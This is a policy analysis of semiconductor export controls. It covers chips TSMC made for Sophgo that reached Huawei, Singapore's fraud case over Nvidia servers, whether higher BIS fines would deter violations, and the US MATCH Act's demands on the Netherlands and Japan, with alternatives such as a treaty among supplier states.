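According to the Commission, 39 governments, including those of Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, have adopted substantially similar export controls on Russia since its 2022 invasion of Ukraine. An investigator who asks another of these countries for help is therefore more likely to find that the sale was illegal there too. No comparable group has adopted common controls on China.

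Confidentiality rules are another obstacle. A licence application can contain prices, customer names and technical designs. US law generally keeps this information from the public unless its release is in the national interest, and EU governments also protect commercial secrets. Officials can share some of it with other governments, but they need a legal basis and must be confident that the recipient will protect it.

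A licensing officer can refuse a sale because of a secret intelligence report about the buyer, but a prosecutor generally needs evidence that the defence can see. The agency that supplied the report may forbid its use in court to protect a source. US intelligence could therefore be enough for the Netherlands to block the export of an etching machine, but not to convict the exporter.

If the Netherlands refuses the licence, the Malaysian trading company can try a supplier in another country. Other EU authorities must consult the Dutch before approving an essentially identical sale, but Japan's METI has no such duty. The Wassenaar Arrangement's notices of refusals cover only items on its lists, not machines that governments have added on their own. Taiwan is not a member of the arrangement.

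Governments can agree to share more information about licence refusals. British authorities can see EU refusals of essentially identical transactions when they license exports from Northern Ireland, because the EU's Dual-Use Regulation still applies there. Under a similar agreement with Japan, METI could learn of a Dutch refusal but would remain free to approve the sale.

### Chips made for Sophgo

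TSMC stopped supplying Huawei in 2020, but chips it made for the Chinese design company Sophgo later reached Huawei. Sophgo has denied any business relationship with Huawei.

The strongest case against TSMC is under American law. The Foreign Direct Product Rule required TSMC to have a US licence if it knew or had reason to know that the chips were for Huawei. BIS would have to show that TSMC at least missed warning signs, such as a design that closely resembled one of Huawei's. If the chips exceeded the US performance threshold for AI chips when TSMC sold them, a sale to any Chinese company would have needed a licence, so BIS would not need to prove a link to Huawei.

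BIS can impose a civil fine of up to twice the value of an illegal sale. In April 2025 Reuters reported that TSMC could face a penalty of $1 billion or more, which would imply sales of at least $500 million.

TSMC probably did not break Taiwanese export law. Taiwan did not add Huawei to its list of restricted buyers until June 2025, and its criminal rule on exports to China covered chipmaking equipment but not finished chips. If someone from Sophgo lied to TSMC about the customer, Taiwanese prosecutors might have been able to bring a fraud case, but they would have needed a suspect they could arrest.

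Sophgo is in China, where supplying Huawei is legal and American investigators have no powers. BIS added Sophgo to the Entity List in January 2025, but the listing only restricts its future purchases and carries no fine for past ones. The United States can most easily punish TSMC, because it depends on American equipment and has factories in Arizona, even though it may have been deceived.

BIS has since put more of the burden on chipmakers. Its Foundry Due Diligence Rule of January 2025 presumes that logic chips made with 16-nanometre or newer processes are restricted AI chips, unless the manufacturer shows otherwise in one of several approved ways. In November 2026 BIS also stopped manufacturers from relying on their customers' stated specifications. TSMC responded by pausing shipments to Chinese designers, according to a report relayed in *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers*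 (Morales, 2026). The rule could therefore also delay ordinary chips for phones, televisions and cars.

Taiwan plans to strengthen its law with prison terms of up to five years for illicit exports of AI servers to China, according to Tom's Hardware's *Taiwan targets illicit AI server exports to China with five-year prison terms*. The penalty would apply more readily to people who knowingly smuggle servers than to a manufacturer deceived by its customer, because Taiwanese criminal law normally requires intent.

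In October 2026, prosecutors in New Taipei indicted ten people over restricted military-grade chips from two American companies. The defendants allegedly resold the chips to Hong Kong for shipment on to China, according to Focus Taiwan's *10 indicted for reselling restricted chips to Hong Kong for China* (2026).

### Why Singapore charged fraud

Singapore police and customs officers raided more than 20 locations and arrested nine people on 26 February 2025 (Fortune, 2025). Prosecutors charged three men with fraud the next day. The case concerned servers from American suppliers that had gone through Singapore to Malaysia and probably contained Nvidia chips. *Singapore Fraud Prosecution Linked to Export Of Servers Allegedly Involving Nvidia Chips*, published by the legal directory Chambers, values the servers at more than $390 million.

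Singapore could not charge the men with breaking US export controls. Its foreign minister told parliament that the country enforces controls agreed by multilateral regimes but has no legal duty to enforce other countries' unilateral ones (The Star, *Servers likely containing Nvidia chips exported to Malaysia*, 2025). However, lying to a supplier or a government agency in Singapore can be fraud under section 424B of the Penal Code, which carries up to 20 years in prison, as home affairs minister K. Shanmugam explained (Ministry of Home Affairs, *Transcript of Media Conference With Mr K Shanmugam*, 2025).

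The alleged lies were about who would use the servers. *Nvidia chips case* (Chua, 2026) reports charges that three executives of the Aperia Group told Dell, Super Micro and Asus between November 2023 and February 2025 that an Aperia company would be the end user. Prosecutors accuse another man of telling Super Micro that his company, Luxuriate Your Life, would keep the servers and lease them out.

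On these charges, prosecutors must prove that the statements were false and dishonest, but not that the servers reached China. Fraud is also a crime in most countries, which should make it easier to ask for foreign help. But the charge depends on a lie, so this law would not stop a sale to China if the buyer told its supplier and the Singapore authorities the truth about it.

The investigators still needed foreign records to establish where the servers went, and they asked the United States and Malaysia for help. Super Micro, an American server maker, gave them limited cooperation, so in July 2025 they asked US authorities to help obtain its records. By November 2026, after repeated requests to the Justice Department and the FBI, they had received "limited information or assistance" about the company, according to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Singapore’s Investigations into Alice Huang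 (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026).

American prosecutors were preparing a related case during this period. In March 2026 they announced the arrest of Super Micro's co-founder and two others for allegedly sending about $2.5 billion worth of servers to China through a front company in South-East Asia. The following month, Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs said in *Investigating breaches of other countries’ export controls* (2026) that the United States had not approached Singapore's government with information about any Singaporean involvement. US officials may have been protecting their own investigation, but they have not explained publicly.

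Singapore and the United States discussed the separate investigation into Megaspeed in Washington in November and agreed to keep talking, according to *Singapore, US commit to continue discussions on Megaspeed case* (Garekar, 2026). Singapore had concluded in February 2026 that it lacked the evidence to charge Megaspeed's former chief executive over the suspected false declarations. It warned her for giving the police inaccurate information and barred her from returning.

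The fraud case has grown, but no verdict had been reported by mid-November 2026. Prosecutors had charged five people and six companies by then, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips fraud* (2026). The latest defendant faces 41 charges over two companies' purchases of 917 servers that he allegedly had reason to believe came from Aperia's fraud. The police have seized about S$1 million from bank accounts and blocked the sale of a house worth about S$55 million. Malaysia, where the servers went next, has since introduced a permit for US-origin AI chips.

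### Whether larger fines would deter

US officials argue that fines for export violations are too low. The maximum civil fine is about $374,000 or twice the value of the sale, whichever is greater. David Peters, who leads BIS enforcement, testified in February 2026 that this was not enough to "punish and deter bad actors". His predecessor, Matthew Axelrod, had made the same argument, according to the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg.

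A bill introduced in November 2025 would raise the limits to $1.2 million or four times the value of the sale, according to *Congressman Keith Self Introduces Bill to Strengthen Enforcement* (Office of Congressman Keith Self, 2025). Japan already allows criminal fines of up to five times the value of the goods.

In a simple model, a fine deters a seller who cares only about money if:

chance of being fined × fine > profit from the sale

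If the profit is 20% of the sale price, a fine of twice the price deters the seller only if they expect more than a 10% chance of being fined. With a fine of four times the price, a chance above 5% is enough. Larger fines can therefore make up for weak detection, but only if authorities impose them.

The Bosch case suggests that they may not. Bosch's penalty was $36 million on sales worth $72 million (Morales, 2026, *Bosch to pay $36 million penalty for $72 million in 'illicit' sales*). That is half the value of the sales and a quarter of the legal maximum, which is twice their value. With penalties at that level, a seller making a 20% profit would expect to lose money only if the chance of being fined were above 40%. Doubling the legal maximum would not change this calculation if BIS kept settling for the same share of the sales.

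The direct evidence for deterrence is weak. BIS reports that its cases brought in $192 million, but that figure doesn't measure how many illegal sales they prevented. Research on ordinary crime generally finds that people respond more to the chance of being caught than to the severity of the punishment. Export violations may differ because companies calculate costs more carefully than most criminals do, but governments cannot easily test this because they don't know how many violations go undetected.

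Fines probably have the most effect on companies like Bosch and TSMC, which have assets and reputations to lose. They do little against a front company that can close before investigators arrive, or against people who stay abroad. None of the six people still under investigation in the Megaspeed case has been in Singapore since the inquiry began.

Some exporters break the rules by mistake, and they need advice as well as the threat of a fine. CSIS's *Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties* reports that US penalties are rising while government training and outreach have slowed. If BIS receives the extra money it has requested, hiring investigators would probably deter smugglers more than raising the maximum penalty, because smugglers would be more likely to get caught.

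## US pressure on allies to match its controls

In late January 2023, the United States reportedly persuaded the Netherlands and Japan to restrict sales of advanced chipmaking equipment to China. The three governments did not publish any terms, so outsiders have to infer them from the equipment rules that took effect in Japan that July and in the Netherlands that September.

These rules covered equipment and the software and technology that go with it. Kevin Wolf, a lawyer who once headed export administration at the US Commerce Department, identified three US controls that neither ally had adopted:

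- on support that a country's own citizens and companies give to advanced chip production in China
- on sales to particular Chinese chipmakers
- on supplies for making chipmaking equipment in China

The gap between US and allied controls on parts for building chipmaking equipment could matter the longest. A Japanese company needed a licence to sell a listed etching tool to the Chinese chipmaker SMIC, but it could sell unlisted parts to Naura, a Chinese company that builds etching tools.

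### Where the time went in 2023

The allied rules took effect nine to eleven months after the US ones, and Chinese companies stocked up in the meantime. Their imports of chipmaking equipment in June and July 2023 reached $5 billion, 72% more than a year earlier. Some of the increase was probably ordinary growth, because the customs data also include tools that no government planned to restrict.

Diplomacy caused less than half of the delay between the US controls and those of Japan and the Netherlands. The three governments reached their reported deal less than four months after the US controls began. Japan then took almost six months to draft its rule, consult companies and give them notice, and the Netherlands took just over seven. Even if both allies had agreed on the first day, Chinese companies would still have had about half a year to buy before the allies' controls took effect.

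### What the MATCH Act would require

Members of Congress introduced the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act, or MATCH Act, on 2 April 2026. Its original text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *MATCH Act* (2026), sets this timetable from the day it becomes law:

1. US officials immediately start asking "allied supplier countries" to adopt matching controls. These are countries that make the covered equipment or its components, apart from China and other countries of concern.
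2. By day 60, the officials list the equipment and factories that the Act covers.
3. By day 150, they either certify to Congress that every supplier country has adopted the controls or name the countries that have not.
4. If they cannot certify this, they extend US controls to equipment from the countries they have named.

The covered equipment includes every immersion DUV lithography machine, regardless of precision, and tools for cobalt deposition, for etching at very low temperatures and for making vertical connections through silicon. Officials would add any other tool that China and the other countries of concern cannot make in high volume and to a comparable standard. Allies would have to refuse all sales of covered equipment to those countries. Sales to factories that foreign companies already own there would be exempt, so Samsung could still equip its plant in Xi'an.

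Stricter rules would apply to certain factories, including any Chinese-owned plant that makes advanced-node chips and all plants belonging to SMIC, the memory makers CXMT and YMTC, Huawei, the chipmaker Hua Hong, or any Chinese maker of chipmaking equipment. Allies would have to stop almost all supplies to these plants, including spare parts that are on no control list. They would also have to refuse licences for servicing, which the bill defines to include remote troubleshooting, software updates, training and sharing good maintenance practice.

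The bill therefore addresses all three of Wolf's gaps. The servicing ban restricts what allied engineers may do, the rules on named companies restrict buyers, and the inclusion of Chinese toolmakers restricts supplies to Naura and its competitors.

US officials could extend US jurisdiction by applying the single-chip test to more foreign tools, or by restricting how foreign toolmakers use essential American components. For example, BIS could forbid ASML from using light sources made in California by its subsidiary Cymer in machines for China.

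Parts of the original text may be broader than its sponsors intended. Its definition of covered factories includes those of any company that has a joint research or technology agreement with Hua Hong or another named company, and does not require the factory to be in China. Read literally, the text could stop ASML from supplying a chip plant in France because the plant's owner had a research agreement with Hua Hong.

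### How the bill changed in April

Later that month Representative Baumgartner of Washington state offered a replacement text in committee, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026). It gives allies more time and softens several of the demands:

| | Version introduced on 2 April | Committee version |
|---|---|---|
| US officials list equipment and factories | By day 60 | By day 90 |
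| Deadline for allies | Day 150 | Day 240 |
| One-time extension | Up to 90 days | Up to 60 days |
| Policy on equipment licences | Denial | Presumption of denial |
| Servicing at covered factories | Licence required, and always refused | Licence required |
| Companies covered beyond advanced-node plants | SMIC, CXMT, YMTC, Huawei, Hua Hong, Chinese toolmakers, and their partners | Chinese toolmakers, and SMIC, CXMT and YMTC where US controls on buyers or uses already applied |

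Reuters' *US Bill Targeting Chinese Chipmaking Scaled Back Under Pressure* attributes the removal of some of the bill's restrictions to objections from allies and US technology companies. The scaled-back bill keeps the ban on immersion DUV sales to all of China.

The committee version is harsher in some ways. It would require officials to consider controls on components such as lasers, optics and DUV light sources, which could make Germany a supplier country because of Zeiss. BIS would also have to write to the heads of allied toolmakers to warn them of the penalties for breaking the new rules.

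The committee version also mentions removing exemptions like the one that BIS's equipment rule gives to exporters in named countries. BIS could easily carry out the threat by deleting the Netherlands and Japan from the list of exempt countries, and many Dutch and Japanese tools would then need US licences.

### Where the bill stood in December 2026

In July 2026, lawmakers moved to attach the MATCH Act and two bills on AI chips to the defence bill that Congress passes every year. Beijing denounced the move as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026). The House passed its version of the defence bill on 22 July (Senate Armed Services Committee, 2026).

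The three measures still needed approval from Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee. He gave it on 3 December, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). Lawmakers had become more willing to act after learning of the relationship between Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and a former executive of Megaspeed, the Singapore company under investigation for diverting Nvidia's chips.

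IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026) reported on 8 December that Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator, thought the MATCH Act was too broad and might have to wait until 2027. But the final House text, released the same day, contained all three measures. Congress was expected to pass them within days, according to The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026). As of 9 December, the House had not yet voted on the text, which would then need the Senate's approval and the president's signature.

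Negotiators changed the bill substantially in April and may have changed it again since, so the final law could set a different deadline from either April version. If the president signed the bill on 20 December, a 150-day deadline would fall on 19 May 2027 and a 240-day deadline on 17 August.

### What the Netherlands and Japan would have to change

Neither country would have to name China in its law. Both versions accept "other controls and licensing policies having the same practical effect", so a country-neutral list would be enough if officials refused the Chinese applications. The necessary changes fall into four groups:

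| Change | Netherlands | Japan |
|---|---|---|
| List the remaining equipment and components | Existing power: a ministerial regulation | Existing power: usually a ministry ordinance |
| Refuse sales of that equipment to China | Existing power, if officials can still make exceptions | Existing power: a change of licensing policy |
| Stop unlisted goods going to covered factories | Probably an EU law or EU sanctions | Probably a Cabinet order to widen the catch-all |
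| Require licences for engineers' repair work | An EU law or EU sanctions | Possibly existing power over services, through a special Cabinet decision |

The Netherlands would have the least difficulty with the list. It could add ASML's remaining immersion machines by removing the limit on alignment error, as quickly as it raised that limit in September 2024.

The Dutch minister would still need a security reason under EU law, and helping American toolmakers compete on equal terms would not qualify. The Dutch government could rely on *Werner* to argue that a breakdown in relations with Washington would affect its security, but it would then have to tell a court that it was acting under American pressure.

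The committee version's presumption of denial is much easier for the Netherlands to follow lawfully than a policy of refusing every application. Under a presumption of denial, the Dutch authority can still weigh each application, as EU law requires. A policy of refusing every application would prevent this, and ASML could challenge it in court.

The Netherlands has no clear power over unlisted valves or the work of visiting engineers, so it would have to rely on refusing licences for listed parts, software and repair technology. US officials would have to decide whether this had the same practical effect as requiring a licence for servicing.

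Japan has more room to act under its existing statute. Its catch-all controls already treat some buyers differently, and the Cabinet could try to extend them to advanced chip plants on the ground of international peace and security. Such an extension would be harder to justify for a Chinese toolmaker with no known military customers. Japan might also be able to use Article 25 of its trade act to require licences for repairs.

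Japan could also comply fully and still lose control over servicing. Both versions of the bill require a US licence for servicing unless officials can certify that all supplier countries have complied, so Japanese engineers could need US licences if South Korea or Germany fell short. The bill lets officials lift controls on items from a country that has complied, but it does not clearly extend this to services.

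### Whether 150 days is enough

In 2023, Japan and the Netherlands would both have missed a deadline of 150 days from the reported deal but met one of 240 days.

Allies would also have less time than it appears, because they would not know exactly what to control until US officials had listed the equipment. The introduced version could leave them 90 days from then. METI's 2023 rule took effect 114 days after its draft was published. To move faster, METI could start earlier on equipment that the bill names, or shorten the two months' notice it gives companies. The committee version would leave 150 days, enough for METI's usual procedure if it drafted the rule quickly.

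Neither deadline is realistic for a new EU law. The Commission proposed the last full revision of the Dual-Use Regulation in September 2016, and the EU adopted it in May 2021. A short amendment should take less time, but the Parliament and the Council would still have to approve it. The EU could adopt sanctions faster if all 27 governments agreed, but there is no sign that they would.

US officials could extend the deadline once if an ally was taking "concrete, verifiable steps" under its own law. A formal European Commission proposal might count as such a step, but the EU could rarely adopt it within the extra 60 or 90 days. The Dutch government could therefore accept every American demand but be unable to meet some of them in time.

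### The argument for compulsion

Supporters of the MATCH Act can make their case in three steps:

1. Allied companies sell and service equipment that American companies may not, so Chinese factories get what US controls should deny them.
2. Persuasion is too slow to stop this.
3. Allies will agree if the United States credibly threatens to extend its own rules to their companies.

The evidence for lost American sales is strongest where American and allied companies compete. Tokyo Electron and American toolmakers both sell etching and deposition equipment, so a Chinese factory that cannot buy from one may be able to buy from the other. American toolmakers also have to stay out of advanced Chinese factories that their Dutch and Japanese competitors still service. The committee version responds to this complaint: it would bar US officials from granting an extension that harmed the technology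 leadership of US companies relative to allied ones.

No American company makes immersion DUV machines, so ASML takes no sales from American competitors when it sells one to China. The case for stopping these sales therefore has to rest on security. That case is reasonable for SMIC, which makes advanced processors, but weaker for a plant that makes simple chips for cars. The bill covers immersion machines for both.

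The claim that persuasion is too slow relies heavily on events in 2023. The Netherlands and Japan have since extended their control lists several times without a MATCH Act. However, little has changed in either country on services and named buyers since Wolf's assessment.

The bill could also set off more stockpiling. If the MATCH Act, introduced in April, became law in December with a 150-day deadline, Chinese companies would have had more than 13 months' warning by the time the deadline arrived. Its drafters recognised this risk and would require officials to explain how they were preventing stockpiling before they could extend the deadline. A rule that governments negotiated in private and brought into force on the day they announced it would give buyers much less time to stockpile.

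Some evidence suggests that US pressure works. In 2024 the Netherlands listed two of ASML's older immersion machines after the United States had brought them under its own export controls. But the Dutch minister had the power to list those two models unilaterally. Threats are less useful when a government lacks the legal power to comply, and the Netherlands cannot legally restrict engineers' labour.

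Compulsion has also failed before. In 1982 the United States lifted its Soviet pipeline controls on European companies within months of imposing them.

Allies might also doubt that the United States would keep up the pressure. BIS suspended its 50% rule after six weeks as part of a deal with China. In 2025 the White House backed Nvidia's successful campaign to remove another chip bill from the defence bill, according to The Business Times. A statute would make the threat more credible because the president could not suspend a statute as easily as BIS suspends a regulation.

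### The Dutch government's objections

The Dutch trade minister, Sjoerdsma, went to Washington in June to discuss the MATCH Act and seemed mainly irritated afterwards, according to NL Times' *Dutch government irritated by U.S. plans for new ASML export restrictions* (2026). The Dutch government formally rejected the bill in November, citing sovereignty and the economic risk to ASML, according to IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026). In December, Sjoerdsma cut short a trip to the Gulf to lobby against the bill again, and the prime minister, Rob Jetten, planned to join the talks the following week.

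The Dutch government's main objection is that the Netherlands should decide for itself what Dutch companies export. ANP's *Kabinet over Match Act* (2026) quotes the cabinet as saying, in Dutch, that it "will not have the law dictated to it". Kenneth Manusama, a Dutch commentator on American affairs, disagrees on the law. He says in EenVandaag's *Ministers én premier Rob Jetten naar Amerika om 'ASML-wet' tegen te houden* (2026) that international law allows the United States to pass such an act, and that the real question is whether it has the power to make the Netherlands comply.

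The bill offers more than one way to extend US control, so both positions are too simple. The United States can clearly stop Cymer from exporting light sources from California, or attach conditions to their use. If BIS relied on such components, the Netherlands could object that the measure was hostile, but would find it hard to call it unlawful. The United States has a much weaker claim over a Dutch company's sale of a Dutch-made machine if the only connection is that the machine contains a chip made with American equipment.

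The economic objection is serious but easy to overstate, because Chinese customers provide about a fifth of ASML's revenue and not all of that is at risk. ASML could still sell older "dry" DUV machines, which print without the layer of water used in immersion machines, to Chinese factories outside the stricter rules, unless US officials added those machines to the list. It would lose all its immersion sales to Chinese-owned plants, and probably much of its income from repairs. IO+'s *Government clashes with U.S. over strict ASML export rules* (2026) reports that the Dutch government also opposed the limits on maintenance. China could retaliate against the Netherlands even if the Dutch government had acted only under American pressure.

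The EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, argued in early December that allies should agree on export restrictions through consultation and not impose them on one another. Some analysts who want tighter controls also stress cooperation. Chen and Tozzi (2026) argue in *Creating Effective Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* that the United States must rally its partners to keep China from getting equipment critical to its military ambitions.

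The case for compulsion is good for equipment that allies can quickly add to their control lists and that competes with American products. It is poor for the servicing ban and the buyer controls, because in Europe these need the consent of governments and institutions that the bill barely affects. If the United States carried out its threat there, it would have control for as long as ASML depended on American components, but ASML would have a strong reason to replace them.

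### A standing agreement among supplier states

The main alternative is a permanent agreement among the countries that make the equipment. Brunel (2024) proposes a treaty in *Adopt a treaty for semiconductor export control*, arguing that without a strong global regime for semiconductors, the United States is vulnerable in the technology race with China.

Such an agreement could avoid the worst features of the Wassenaar Arrangement. Russia would not be a member, so it could not block additions to the control list. Members could promise to respect one another's refusals, which would stop a buyer turned down in the Netherlands from buying in Japan instead. They could also bring new controls into force on the same day to limit stockpiling.

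A binding treaty would give several governments legal powers that American pressure cannot:

- Article 17 of the EU Dual-Use Regulation lets the Commission add items to the common list if member states have committed to control them by ratifying a treaty. This would remove the main legal doubt about the 500 series.
- Article 25 of Japan's trade act lets the government restrict services in order to carry out a treaty, so Japan could control repairs without stretching the law.
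- South Korea's trade ministry can list items under "multilateral export control cooperation", and a treaty among several suppliers would clearly qualify.
- British ministers can impose controls to carry out an international obligation.

The EU would still need to pass its own law covering European engineers, but it would be keeping a promise rather than yielding to a threat.

A binding treaty on exports would take time to negotiate. Governments closed CoCom in 1994 and took until 1996 to found the Wassenaar Arrangement, which has much looser rules. A treaty would also involve the EU's exclusive power over trade, so the Netherlands probably could not sign one alone. An informal arrangement like the existing regimes would be quicker and might be enough for South Korea, but it would give Japan and the Commission a weaker legal basis than a treaty.

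Members could also break their promises. The MATCH Act would address this by requiring US officials to restore American controls within 60 days of finding that an ally had materially weakened its own. A supplier agreement would need its own penalty, such as letting the other members withhold components from a country that undercut them.

An agreement with allies would also bind the United States, which may be why Congress prefers a statute. The MATCH Act gives allies no say if the United States loosens its own controls on AI chips, as it did for Nvidia's H200 in January 2026. Dutch and Japanese officials would have a stronger reason to refuse sales of lithography machines if they could hold the United States to similar limits on the chips made with those machines.

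The two approaches could work together. The committee version would let US officials lift their controls on equipment from any country that adopted matching controls, so Congress could treat membership of a supplier agreement as proof that a country had done so. Congress would then have to give the members enough time to negotiate, and would have to accept their judgement on which machines need controls.

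The United States already leads Pax Silica, an alliance on chip and AI supply chains that might host the talks. The Netherlands joined despite the dispute over ASML, according to Tom's Hardware's *US secures Netherlands for Pax Silica alliance in key win*. The group has no common control list, however, and Taiwan had been invited but had not signed.
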